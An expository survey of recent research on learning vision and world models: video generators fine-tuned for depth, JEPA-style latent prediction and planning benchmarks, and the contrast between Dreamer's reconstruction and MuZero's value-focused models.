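In July, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, did something similar with Wan 2.1, an open generator that makes videos from written descriptions. (Kaiming He, who led the work on masked autoencoders, co-wrote both papers.) Wan is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into video. In the version it uses, training mixes a compressed video x₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

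xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε,

and the network predicts the difference ε − x₀. If one number in the code is 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.25, the network receives 1.25 and should answer −3. Subtracting 0.25 times that answer from 1.25 gives back the original 2. To generate a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over about 50 steps.

Wang and colleagues gave the network a clean video instead, set t to 0, and fine-tuned it to output the answer in a single pass. They called the result GenCeption. Most of the fine-tuning data were 7,500 artificial videos of computer-generated people. To compare pretraining methods, they fine-tuned other networks on the same videos to estimate depth, the distance of each point from the camera. These included V-JEPA, a 2024 version of LeCun's design for video, and VideoMAE V2, a masked autoencoder for video. The last two rows of the table show specialist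 systems built on networks pretrained in other ways.

| Network | Weights | What pretraining predicted | Fine-tuning frames | Mean error | Pixels within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | Representations | 0.9 million | 28.1% | 52.2% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | Hidden pixels | 0.9 million | 15.4% | 66.9% |
| Wan 2.1, small | 1.3 billion | Video from captions | 0.9 million | 12.2% | 85.8% |
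| Wan 2.1, large | 14 billion | Video from captions | 0.9 million | 9.3% | 90.7% |
| Wan 2.1, large | 14 billion | Video from captions | 1.23 million | 7.1% | 93.8% |
| D4RT, from VideoMAE | 1 billion | Hidden pixels | 86 million | 8.2% | 91.7% |
| VGGT-Ω, from DINOv3 | 1 billion | Representations | 600 million | 6.7% | 95.2% |

With the same fine-tuning, the video generator clearly did best. Without pretraining, the same design learned almost nothing from the artificial fine-tuning videos, and it did better the more pretrained layers the researchers kept. The fine-tuned network also handled real footage, scenes with several people and even animals, although each fine-tuning video showed a single person.

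Wang and colleagues say that GenCeption performs about as well as the leading specialists with 7 to 500 times less training data. The frame counts in the table give about 70 times less than D4RT and 490 times less than VGGT-Ω. These ratios cover only fine-tuning. They leave out the huge collection of captioned video on which Wan had already trained, but they also leave out the specialists' pretraining, so the comparison shows that Wan needed much less additional data to become good at depth.

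VGGT-Ω has the lowest error in the table, and it started from DINOv3, which learns by matching representations without generating images. With enough fine-tuning, a network that did not learn to generate can still do better than ones that did, so the table doesn't show that generating pixels is the best way to learn depth.

### Prompts without tuning

Vision Banana is not open to outside researchers, and its tuning included labelled examples of every task, so its scores alone can't show what the generator could do before tuning. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) therefore gave ordinary generators only a written instruction. In September, they compared 20 models, including specialists, on 500 images from each of 11 data sets.

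The best image generators beat specialist systems at finding objects in some tests. One test uses indirect requests, such as asking for the place where a piano player should sit. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 70.3 on it, against 62.5 for the best specialist system in the comparison, which combined SAM 3 with a language model. On manga drawings, Nano Banana Pro scored 55.9 and the best specialist scored 18.0. Specialists did better on standard photographs with simple descriptions.

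The generators did much worse on geometry. Nano Banana Pro's estimates of indoor depth were off by 12.3% on average, even after the researchers fitted the scale to the true distances, while Depth Anything V2 was off by 4.5%. None of the generators could reliably paint surface directions, and some produced convincing pictures that were entirely wrong.

One open generator, Qwen-Edit, had a depth error of only 5.6%. Its makers included depth examples in its training, so Di and colleagues treat this score as close to a supervised one. The makers of the commercial generators don't disclose their training data, so those generators may also have been trained on depth examples. The manga result is harder to explain by training on labeled examples, because few people have outlined objects in manga for that purpose.

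Many of the failures had little to do with vision. Some generators redrew the scene instead of marking it, so the answer no longer lined up with the photograph. Others returned the photograph almost unchanged. Asking more clearly for the object in white and everything else in black raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 from 24.6 to 52.5 on one test. A model can therefore score low without tuning even if it has learned a good deal.

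### What the tuning adds

In *Open Vision Banana*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) repeated the Google experiment in November with public data and two open generators, the 4- and 9-billion-weight versions of FLUX.2 Klein. This let them measure the network before, during and after tuning.

On the indirect requests, the smaller, open generator scored 24.1 before tuning and 67.9 after, both times with a language model rewording the requests. Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 without tuning or rewording, and Vision Banana scored 79.3 with Gemini rewording the requests. The methods differ too much for exact comparison, but the starting model clearly matters, since Nano Banana Pro could already do most of this task untuned, while the open generator got most of its score from tuning.

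The larger open model scored 65.6 on street scenes, below Vision Banana's 69.9. Jadon and colleagues raised the open model's score to 73.9 by prompting it 20 times with different colours for each class and combining the answers by vote. The voting mostly corrected cases where the network outlined a region well but painted it the wrong colour. To measure how much such mistakes lowered the score, they assigned the correct class to every region the network had drawn, which raised the score from 65.4 to 85.9. With the same correction, the score was already 83.6 about an eighth of the way through training, when the uncorrected score was 51.1. So the network could outline objects early, and most of the later tuning taught it to use the requested colours.

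Even the early measurement came after more than two million training examples, so the outlines may not come from pretraining alone. Jadon and colleagues compared the frozen features of the untuned generators with those of DINOv3 on three tasks, which is a cleaner test of what pretraining contributes.

| Task | Untuned generator, 9 billion weights | The same after tuning | DINOv3, 7 billion weights |
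|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the main object | 52.5 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 59.3 | 61.9 | 56.1 |
| Matching points between two views of a room | 25.6 | 30.5 | 40.7 |

The untuned generator was slightly better than DINOv3 at matching parts, such as the ears of two different cats, though the DINOv3 paper reports a higher 58.7 for its model with larger images. The generator was slightly worse at finding objects and much worse at matching points in a room. Jadon and colleagues had not trained it on vision tasks, so its features are good evidence for the transfer claim. They also contradict any general rule that generators learn poor features for perception.

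Balestriero and LeCun's theorem about Gaussian noise, the kind diffusion models learn to remove, doesn't rule this out. The theorem concerns linear networks, and their experiments used much smaller autoencoders. A diffusion model has billions of weights and must work at every level of noise. When the noise hides nearly all the detail, recognising the object is probably one of the few ways left to predict that detail.

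### Captions, scale and generation

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that generating images gives a network general visual knowledge, much as predicting text gives a language model general knowledge of language. Wang and colleagues go further and suggest that the generative objective is essential, rather than just the data or the size of the network. Their experiments make the first conclusion plausible but can't establish that the generative objective is essential.

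The number of weights is probably not the main reason for Wan's lead. The small Wan has only 30% more weights than the larger VideoMAE V2, but its depth estimates were within 25% of the true depth for 19 percentage points more of the pixels. Making Wan ten times larger added only 5 points. The amount and variety of pretraining data are harder to rule out, because the networks learned from different datasets.

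Captions are the bigger problem, because modern generators learn what an image looks like given a description of it, while Image GPT and the masked autoencoders learned from images alone. A caption such as "a stretching cat next to a sleeping one" is a kind of label, although people usually write captions for another purpose. By a strict definition, then, these generators are not unsupervised. Nano Banana Pro also belongs to Google's Gemini family, so some of its skill with indirect requests may come from training on text.

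Captions matter more for some tasks than for others. They name objects and describe what they are doing, which is almost exactly what a network needs to find an object from a description, but they rarely give the distance to a wall in metres. Wan's result on depth is therefore better evidence for learning by generation than Vision Banana's result on finding objects from descriptions. We would also expect the depth result from the rule of Schölkopf and colleagues, since the distance and shape of objects are among the causes of the pixels.

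Separating these influences would require training the same network design on the same videos in three ways: generating the video with captions, generating it without captions, and predicting representations. None of these papers makes this comparison. So far, generation has worked well for learning to see when combined with captions, enormous scale and some fine-tuning on labelled data, but how much each contributes is unknown.

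The generators are also slow. Di and colleagues timed open ones at between one and two images a minute, compared with 828 for Depth Anything V2. For a robot that only needs to measure its distance from a table, a specialized model is still the obvious choice.

### The nearest example or a law

Wang and colleagues see their results as strong evidence for a universal "world model" inside video generators. But depth, surface direction and camera position describe what is already in the video. A network that gets them right tracks at least part of the state of the world, but it may still be wrong about what happens next.

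A network can predict familiar videos well without learning the rule behind them. Suppose two networks train on 1,001 videos of balls rolling at constant speed, with speeds evenly spaced from 1 to 2 metres per second. One learns that distance is speed multiplied by time, while the other copies the training video with the closest speed. For any new speed in that range, the copying network is wrong by at most 0.0005 metres per second. After one second its ball is within half a millimetre of the right place, an error nobody would notice in a video. But for a ball at 3 metres per second, it copies the fastest ball it has seen and is a metre short after one second.

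In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls that moved, collided and fell according to simple laws of mechanics, then tested them inside and outside the range of the training data. Brodjian and colleagues report that the generators predicted accurately within that range but extrapolated poorly beyond it. Larger networks and more data did not solve the problem. The generators seemed to imitate the most similar training video, with an object's colour and size counting more towards similarity than its speed. Colour has no effect on how a ball moves, but it affects every pixel of the ball, so it is very important for a network that has to reproduce pixels.

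The toy world of Brodjian and colleagues, in which discs drift at constant speed past a row of light sensors, suggests how a network can predict well without using a law of motion. A list of the discs' positions and velocities would be enough to calculate every future frame, but the network seems never to have formed such a list. Changing the network's internal numbers worked best when the researchers described a disc by how wide it appeared to the sensors and how far to the side, instead of by its position in space.

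Physics-IQ (2025) showed video generators the beginning of short, filmed physical experiments and compared their continuations with what had happened. All the generators fell far short of real footage, and those that made the most realistic videos were not the most physically accurate.

Both tests used generators from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much better, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do today. More varied training data also make extrapolation less necessary, because a network trained on balls moving at almost every speed will rarely have to go beyond its examples. Kang and colleagues found that their generators got better at new combinations of familiar elements as the training data covered more combinations. That may be enough for many uses, but such broad coverage makes it hard to tell whether a commercial generator has learned a physical law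 or is copying examples, since outsiders cannot choose a test that they know to be outside its training data.

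## Predicting representations instead of pixels: LeCun's JEPA

LeCun gave up on predicting pixels but still wanted a machine that learns how the world works by watching it. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, instead predicts a representation of what comes next. Generative models have since turned out to be good at learning visual representations, so the stronger argument for JEPA is now that its predictions are a better basis for choosing actions.

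### A ball that may roll either way

When a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the squared error favours a blur of both. To put numbers on this, let the next frame have only two pixels, one on each side, with brightness 1 where the ball is. The two possible frames are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network that predicts (a, b) has an average squared error of

½[(1 − a)² + b²] + ½[a² + (1 − b)²],

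which is smallest at a = b = ½. This blur costs 0.5 every time. A network that always bets on the left pays 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average.

The blur comes more from the squared error than from predicting pixels. A diffusion model learns the whole distribution of frames and can generate a sharp one with the ball on one side. But it still has to learn how likely every ripple in the curtain is. The ripples don't help a robot catch the ball, so LeCun wants an encoder that can leave them out.

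LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a machine with six parts. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state would change under a series of actions. A cost module scores the predicted states using both fixed drives that engineers build in and a trained estimate of future costs. An actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost, a short-term memory stores states, and a configurator sets up the other parts for the task at hand. The machine would learn mostly by observation and act mostly by planning, with as little reinforcement learning as possible.

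In this plan, the world model is a stack of JEPAs. The lowest predicts the near future in some detail, and the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. The predictor can also take an extra input that represents whatever nobody could know in advance. With the ball, that input would have two settings, left and right, and the predictor would make one clear prediction for each. Most working systems so far have neither the stack nor the extra input.

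### One training step, and how it can go wrong

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), who include LeCun, built one of the simplest JEPAs that can plan. Its training data are recordings of simulated robots, with the actions but without labels or rewards. Each training step has four parts:

1. The encoder turns the current frame, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, into a representation zₜ of 192 numbers.
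2. The predictor takes zₜ, usually the representations of a few earlier frames, and the action aₜ, and outputs a guess ẑₜ₊₁.
3. The same encoder turns the real next frame into zₜ₊₁.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖².

The system never turns a representation back into a picture. This saves computation but makes collapse possible, since an encoder that gives every frame the same 192 numbers brings the loss to zero. A network that predicts pixels can't collapse this way, because it can't change the pixels it must match.

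Researchers have three main remedies. The V-JEPA family of video models uses a teacher, a second copy of the encoder, to produce the targets. Training doesn't adjust the teacher directly, but after each step its weights move slightly towards those of the first encoder, for example by θ̄ ← 0.998 θ̄ + 0.002 θ, so that it trails by about 500 steps. A constant representation would still have zero loss, but in practice training seldom produces one, and nobody fully understands why. Maes and colleagues point out that this procedure does not, in general, minimise any well-defined objective.

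A second remedy adds penalties on the variance and covariance of the representation. For each number in the representation, the variance penalty is about max(0, 1 − s), where s is the number's standard deviation over a batch of examples. The penalty is 1 for a constant, 0.6 for a number with s = 0.4, and zero when s is at least 1. With this term alone, all 192 numbers could be copies of the ball's horizontal position, so a covariance term penalises numbers that vary together. PLDM, an earlier JEPA for planning, applies such terms both across examples and over time. Its training score has seven terms with six weights to tune, and Maes and colleagues had to try 256 settings to find good weights.

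LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, needs only one extra term, called SIGReg. It projects the representations onto many random directions (1,024 in LeWorldModel) and tests whether the values h along each direction look like draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The test statistic is

T = ∫ w(t) · |average of exp(ith) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt,

where w(t) is a weighting function and i is the square root of −1. If every h is 0, the average is 1 at every t, while the Gaussian's value at t = 2 is only 0.14, so collapse brings a large penalty. If half the values are +1 and half are −1, the mean and variance are right, but the average at t = 2 is cos 2 ≈ −0.42, so the test catches this too. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution that is Gaussian in every direction is Gaussian as a whole. This is the condition under which Klindt and colleagues proved that LeJEPA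 can recover the latents up to a rotation.

Even when collapse is prevented, the representation can leave out useful information. Suppose it has room for one number, which must have variance 1. If that number is the direction in which the ball rolls, and earlier frames don't help predict it, the best prediction is the average, 0, and the mean squared error is 1. If the number is the ball's speed, and earlier frames predict it with a correlation of 0.9, the error is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Training would therefore keep the speed and drop the direction, even if the robot needs the direction to catch the ball. Now suppose the wall behind the ramp has a different colour in each video but never changes during one. The colour can be predicted with zero error, so training would keep it instead of the speed or direction. A JEPA can thus waste capacity on a static background, much as a network that predicts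 pixels can waste it on a moving curtain. Sobal, LeCun and colleagues described this weakness of JEPAs in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022).

### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test infants' understanding of physics by showing them impossible events and measuring how long they look. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, Garrido, LeCun and colleagues (2025) adapted this test for V-JEPA, a model trained to predict the representations of hidden parts of ordinary videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, for example, an object goes behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops. They measured surprise as the distance between the predicted and actual representations, and counted a pair as correct if the impossible clip had the higher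 surprise.

V-JEPA was right on 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a standard test of this kind, while a network trained to predict pixels stayed near chance, at about 50%. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on about a week of video did better than chance. On two other tests, V-JEPA scored only 66% and 62%. It did well at judging whether objects persist but poorly on collisions and other interactions between objects. On IntPhys 2, a harder test from the same year, most models performed at chance, although people found it easy.

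These results are good evidence that latent prediction can teach a network, without labels, that objects continue to exist. They don't show that the network could predict the effects of actions, because V-JEPA had no input for actions.

LeWorldModel does have one, and Maes and colleagues gave it a similar test. Its measured surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but not significantly when an object suddenly changed colour. This looks like the selectivity LeCun hoped for, with the encoder representing position but not colour, though the model's planning was much less selective.

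### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

Meta tested LeCun's plan on real robots in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, without information about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, with the arm's movements as an input. To act, the robot received a picture of the goal and searched for movements predicted to lead to a representation close to that of the picture.

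They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded robot actions and has no world model.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
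| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA. Cosmos took about four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and rarely succeeded in handling an object.

This division of labour makes sense, because passive video can teach a network what scenes contain but can't reliably teach it what its own actions would do. The recordings with actions made up less than 0.01% of the total hours. The results are modest, though. For the two placing tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and they had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked well. Octo also differs from V-JEPA 2 in almost every respect, so we can't tell from its low scores which difference mattered.

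### Planning with 15 million weights

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million weights, and can be trained on one graphics chip in a few hours. Its main test is Push-T, a simulated game in which a dot must push a T-shaped block into a given position. The planner encodes a picture of the goal and draws 300 random series of actions. It uses the predictor to estimate where each series would lead, keeps the 30 whose predicted end is closest to the goal, and draws the next 300 around those. On Push-T, it repeats this up to 30 times.

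With goals 25 steps away and 50 actions allowed, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of attempts, compared with 78% for PLDM and 92% for DINO-WM, which avoids collapse by using the frozen DINOv2 encoder. LeWorldModel also planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM because it represents each frame with one set of numbers instead of about 200 sets.

LeWorldModel did worse than both on Two-Room, the simplest task, where a dot has to go through a door. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg is a poor fit for a world with so few latent variables, since it pushes them to spread over a Gaussian with 192 dimensions. But a linear probe could read the dot's position as well from LeWorldModel as from PLDM, so the planner failed for some reason other than missing information about position. This is further evidence that probes alone are not enough to judge a world model.

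When the researchers also trained LeWorldModel to reconstruct the frames, its success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that reconstruction made it encode visual details irrelevant to control. This agrees with LeCun's argument against predicting pixels, but routine engineering choices had similar or larger effects. Removing dropout from the predictor cut success to 78%, and a larger predictor cut it to 87%.

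### The same planner with four encoders

Comparisons between complete systems leave it unclear what the pretraining contributed. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (May 2026) compared four frozen video encoders with about 300 million weights each. They gave every encoder the same small predictor and planner, and used them to control a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer or close a door. They then added noise, artificial snow or missing patches to the video, and finally tested a window-opening task that none of the predictors had trained on.

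| Encoder | What pretraining predicted | Clean video | Degraded video | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Representations | 98% | 46% | 35 of 40 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | 97% | 22% | 34 of 40 |
| VideoMAE V2 | Hidden pixels | 35% | 1% | 0 of 40 |
| VideoPrism | Matching captions, then masked prediction | 32% | 7% | 5 of 40 |

To test whether the robot's success depended on the world model, the researchers replaced the trained predictor with a random one. With V-JEPA 2 and clean video, the robot still closed the door in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 before. It can do that task without prediction, by making movements that bring the scene closer in appearance to the goal. With V-JEPA 2.1 and snow in the video, the same replacement reduced successes from 28 of 30 to none. The results on degraded video are therefore better evidence about world models than those on clean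 video.

They also compared models pretrained on different amounts of data. The original V-JEPA learned from about 2 million clips and V-JEPA 2 from 22 million, but they were almost equally good at naming actions in a standard set of videos (70.3% and 70.1%) and equally sensitive to whether a video ran backwards. On kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view, the extra data raised the score by nine points. VideoPrism was pretrained on the most data but usually scored lowest.

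A stable representation can be a bad sign, because an encoder whose output barely changes when the video is damaged may also be insensitive to what is happening in it. With half of the video patches missing, VideoPrism's representation stayed more than 98% similar to the original, but its accuracy at naming actions fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's representation changed more, yet its accuracy was 46.1%.

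This is the best evidence so far that predicting representations helps with planning, but it has gaps. The planner followed intermediate pictures taken from an expert's solution. The encoders had learned from different videos at different resolutions, so Alrasheed and colleagues say only that their findings are consistent with an effect of the training objective. Only one network in the comparison, a masked autoencoder, had learned purely from pixels. The video generator Wan beat both that autoencoder and the original V-JEPA in Google's comparison of depth estimates, but nobody has tested Wan on this planning task.

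### A different background colour

Also in May, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind LeWorldModel, reported less favorable results. It introduced a common set of tests and first confirmed the earlier scores on Push-T, with 94% for LeWorldModel, 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, LeWorldModel scored 72%, while a network that only imitated recorded actions scored 84%.

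The starting positions and goals in all of those tests came from expert play, as did the training data. When the researchers took the positions and goals from random play instead, success dropped to about half for the two JEPAs trained from scratch and to a fifth for DINO-WM. The researchers then changed one property of the scene at a time.

| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
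|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |

Changing the background colour does not change the physics of the game. LeWorldModel coped with backgrounds close to the original white and with green ones, perhaps because the target in the ordinary game is green. The researchers conclude that it relied on particular colour contrasts instead of the task's geometry. So the encoder had not learned to ignore colour, even though a sudden change of colour had hardly raised the model's surprise.

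They also compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans, using 256 attempts in each of four conditions. Errors grew as the conditions moved away from the training data, but within each condition the errors for successes and failures largely overlapped, probably because the average error counts every part of the representation equally, while a plan may depend on a small part of it, such as the angle of the block. LeCun criticized pixel error for measuring the wrong things, and error in representation space can have the same fault.

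Huo, Song and Luo (2026), in *Flow-JEPA*, found that a patch of noise in the background, away from every relevant object, cut LeWorldModel's average success on four tasks from 86% to 67%. They blame the predictor as well as the encoder. The predictor makes a single guess for each step and feeds it into the next, so errors build up, and it has never trained on slightly wrong representations. Flow-JEPA instead generates a whole series of future representations from random noise, using the same kind of training as the video generator Wan. Its average success was 92% on clean video and 86% with the noisy patch.

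Flow-JEPA is in effect a generative model of representations. It can assign some probability to a ball on the left and some to a ball on the right. LeWorldModel's predictor has to average the two, which produces a blur in representation space instead of in pixels. If results like this hold up, they could weaken LeCun's case against generative modelling without weakening his case against predicting pixels.

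### Learning the actions as well

A planner that starts from random actions wastes most of its effort on useless ones. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, whose team includes Balestriero, trained one network of 17 million weights to predict both the next representation and the actions that the recordings contain. Its loss is

L = (error in the next representation) + (error in the actions) + 0.04 · SIGReg.

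Training uses both errors to adjust the same encoder. To plan, the system samples likely actions from what it has learned and predicts their results. It then improves the actions by calculating how small changes to them would bring the predicted outcome closer to the goal.

Over ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded in 93.5% of attempts on average and LeWorldModel in 50.9%. On a task that required two arms to pass an object, LeWAM scored 83.3% and LeWorldModel 2.8%. When goals were 100 steps away, LeWAM averaged 46.2% on four tasks and LeWorldModel 10.9%, and LeWAM planned about 32 times faster.

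Fu and colleagues first had to fix some of the scoring. Under the original rule for the cube task, a robot that did nothing succeeded 42.7% of the time, because the cube often started close enough to its goal. Adding a condition on the gripper's position reduced this to 2.7%. On another task, hanging up a tool, a robot that did nothing still succeeded 22.7% of the time, so LeWorldModel's 35.4% there is only weak evidence that it can do the task.

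Most of the improvement seems to come from the learned actions. On four tasks, LeWAM succeeded 86.7% of the time when it acted on its first suggestion without planning. Without the part that suggests actions, LeWAM had to search from random ones, and its world model was about as good as LeWorldModel on Push-T but better on the cube task.

Learning actions also changed what the encoder kept. On Push-T, a linear probe explained less of the variance in the block's state than it did with LeWorldModel (90%, down from 95%), but more of the variance in the robot's position (86%, up from 80%) and in its next actions (40%, up from 29%). Learning actions also prevented collapse. Without SIGReg, a probe could read nothing from LeWorldModel's representation, while LeWAM's still held most of the information, because a constant representation can't be used to predict actions that differ. SIGReg was still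 useful, since planning added 14.7 points to LeWAM's success on Push-T with it and only 2.7 without it.

This comes close to training for tasks. LeWAM received no reward, and its goals were later frames of the same recordings. But a network that learns which action an expert took in a given situation is a discriminative model, with the action as its label, and many of the recordings showed people or programs performing the task used in the test. Fu and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task. Their results therefore suggest that predicting representations is not enough to make an encoder keep the information that control requires, and they do not test the claim about general ability. Two other 2026 papers describe similar designs. *JEPA-WAM* trains action and prediction through one shared network, and *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* presents a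 different model also called LeWAM.

The advantage disappeared on physical robots. Fu and colleagues tested LeWAM on three tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and let it act directly, without planning. It succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 39% for Diffusion Policy, an established method that only imitates.

### Sixteen thousand hours awake

LeCun's case for video over text rests on a comparison he has made in many talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. The optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes per second, so the child has received

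5.8 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes. A large language model trains on perhaps 3 × 10¹³ tokens of about 3 bytes each, which is close to 10¹⁴ bytes. Reading that much text at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take a person around half a million years. The child has taken in as much data in four years, and LeCun concludes that text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence.

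The main objection is that the number of bytes doesn't measure knowledge. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment before, while people write down mainly what they think is worth telling. LeCun replies that redundancy is an advantage, because a learner can only find structure in data that are partly predictable. That is true, but it also means we can't tell from the total number of bytes which source a learner can learn more from. Children born blind also acquire common sense without any visual data.

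V-JEPA 2 provides a rough test of whether AI mainly needs more visual data. It was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, and the robot that used it grasped a box in one attempt out of four. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the network is far smaller than a brain and it learned from short clips that people had filmed, while a child chooses where to look and what to touch. But if those differences explain the gap, a shortage of visual data was not the main problem.

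LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, to pursue this programme. In March 2026 the company announced it had raised about $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. None of the experiments described here came from AMI Labs. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's work, and LeCun's affiliation on *LeWorldModel* and *stable-worldmodel* is New York University. The networks in these experiments had at most a billion or so weights, compared with hundreds of billions in the largest language models, so the results are weak evidence of what a JEPA could do with a billion dollars of funding.

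## Does an agent need to model everything it sees? Dreamer and MuZero

LeCun wants an encoder that can ignore the ripples in the curtain, but a JEPA has no task that determines what matters. Reinforcement learning can supply one, because an agent that earns rewards could model only what affects them. Two families of systems differ on whether to do this. Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed Dreamer, which learns to reconstruct its observations and then practises inside the model it has learned. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learns a model that predicts rewards, future success and good moves, but not what the next screen will look like.

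### Practising in a dream

Dreamer's approach goes back to Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* of 2018. They recorded random play of a game and trained a VAE to compress each frame into a few dozen numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, then learned to predict the next set of numbers from the current ones and the action. Only the last part, a controller with about a thousand weights, learned from reward.

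In one experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller to dodge fireballs in a version of the game Doom, using only the model's predictions. At first, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. It had found movements that stopped the model from producing fireballs. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, these movements no longer worked, and the controller survived for an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

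### Dreamer's training loop

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its parts all learn at the same time, in a loop of four steps:

1. The agent plays and stores the frames, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on stored sequences. An encoder turns each frame into a representation, and a recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier representations and actions. From both together, the model reconstructs the frame and predicts the reward and whether the game continues. From the memory alone, it also predicts the representation.
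3. Starting from stored situations, the model imagines about 15 steps ahead. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network estimates the reward still to come.
4. Training makes the actor's more successful imagined actions more probable and corrects the critic's estimates.

When it plays, the agent follows the actor without looking ahead. A reward counts for 0.3% less with each step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away still has 74% of its value.

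The world model's loss is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep.

The first term trains Dreamer to reconstruct the frame and to predict the reward and the end of the game. The second trains the memory to predict the encoder's output, and the third trains the encoder to give outputs that are easy to predict. Alone, the last two terms could lead to the same collapse that can occur in a JEPA. Dreamer avoids it because it must also reconstruct the frame, and because each of those two terms stops affecting training once it falls below 1 nat.

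### MuZero's training loop

MuZero has three networks. The first, h, turns the recent observations into a hidden state s⁰. The second, g, takes a hidden state and an action and gives a reward and the next hidden state. The third, f, gives a value, which estimates later success, and a probability for each possible move.

To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible futures. It uses g to follow promising moves from one hidden state to the next and f to judge where they lead. The moves that the search explores most often become the target π for the move probabilities, since a search usually finds better moves than a first guess. MuZero then plays, stores the game and trains on it. From a stored position, it applies the next few recorded actions and adds up the errors at each step k:

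loss = Σₖ [error in reward + error in value + error in move probabilities].

This sum has no term for the next observation, so the hidden state after a move can be any set of numbers as long as the three predictions are accurate.

This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceed it at Go, even though AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game and MuZero's had to rely on the learned function g. The survey *World Models* describes MuZero as predicting "only planning-relevant quantities".

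### A television behind the cup

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for touching a cup on a table, and a television is playing behind the table. In each frame of 64 by 64 pixels, the screen covers 800 pixels and the cup covers 25. A model that paints the screen a uniform grey has a squared error of, say, 0.05 per screen pixel, or 40 in total. A model that leaves out the cup, which differs from the table by 0.4 in brightness, has an error of 25 × 0.4² = 4. Learning to reconstruct the broadcast would therefore reduce Dreamer's reconstruction error ten times as much as learning to reconstruct the cup.

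*MuDreamer* (2024) points out that Dreamer's reconstruction loss forces all information about the observation through the model's hidden state. The term L_rep discourages keeping the broadcast, which is hard to predict, but it has only a tenth of the reconstruction loss's weight. Predicting the reward also gives Dreamer some incentive to keep information about the cup. A large enough network can keep both the cup and the broadcast.

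MuZero does not need to model the broadcast. Two frames that differ only in what is on television lead to the same rewards, values and best moves, so the network can give them the same hidden state without making its predictions worse. It can then use all its capacity for the arm and the cup. But every reward is zero until the gripper first touches the cup, and until then a network that always predicts zero is never wrong. Dreamer can already learn how the arm moves and what a cup looks like during that time.

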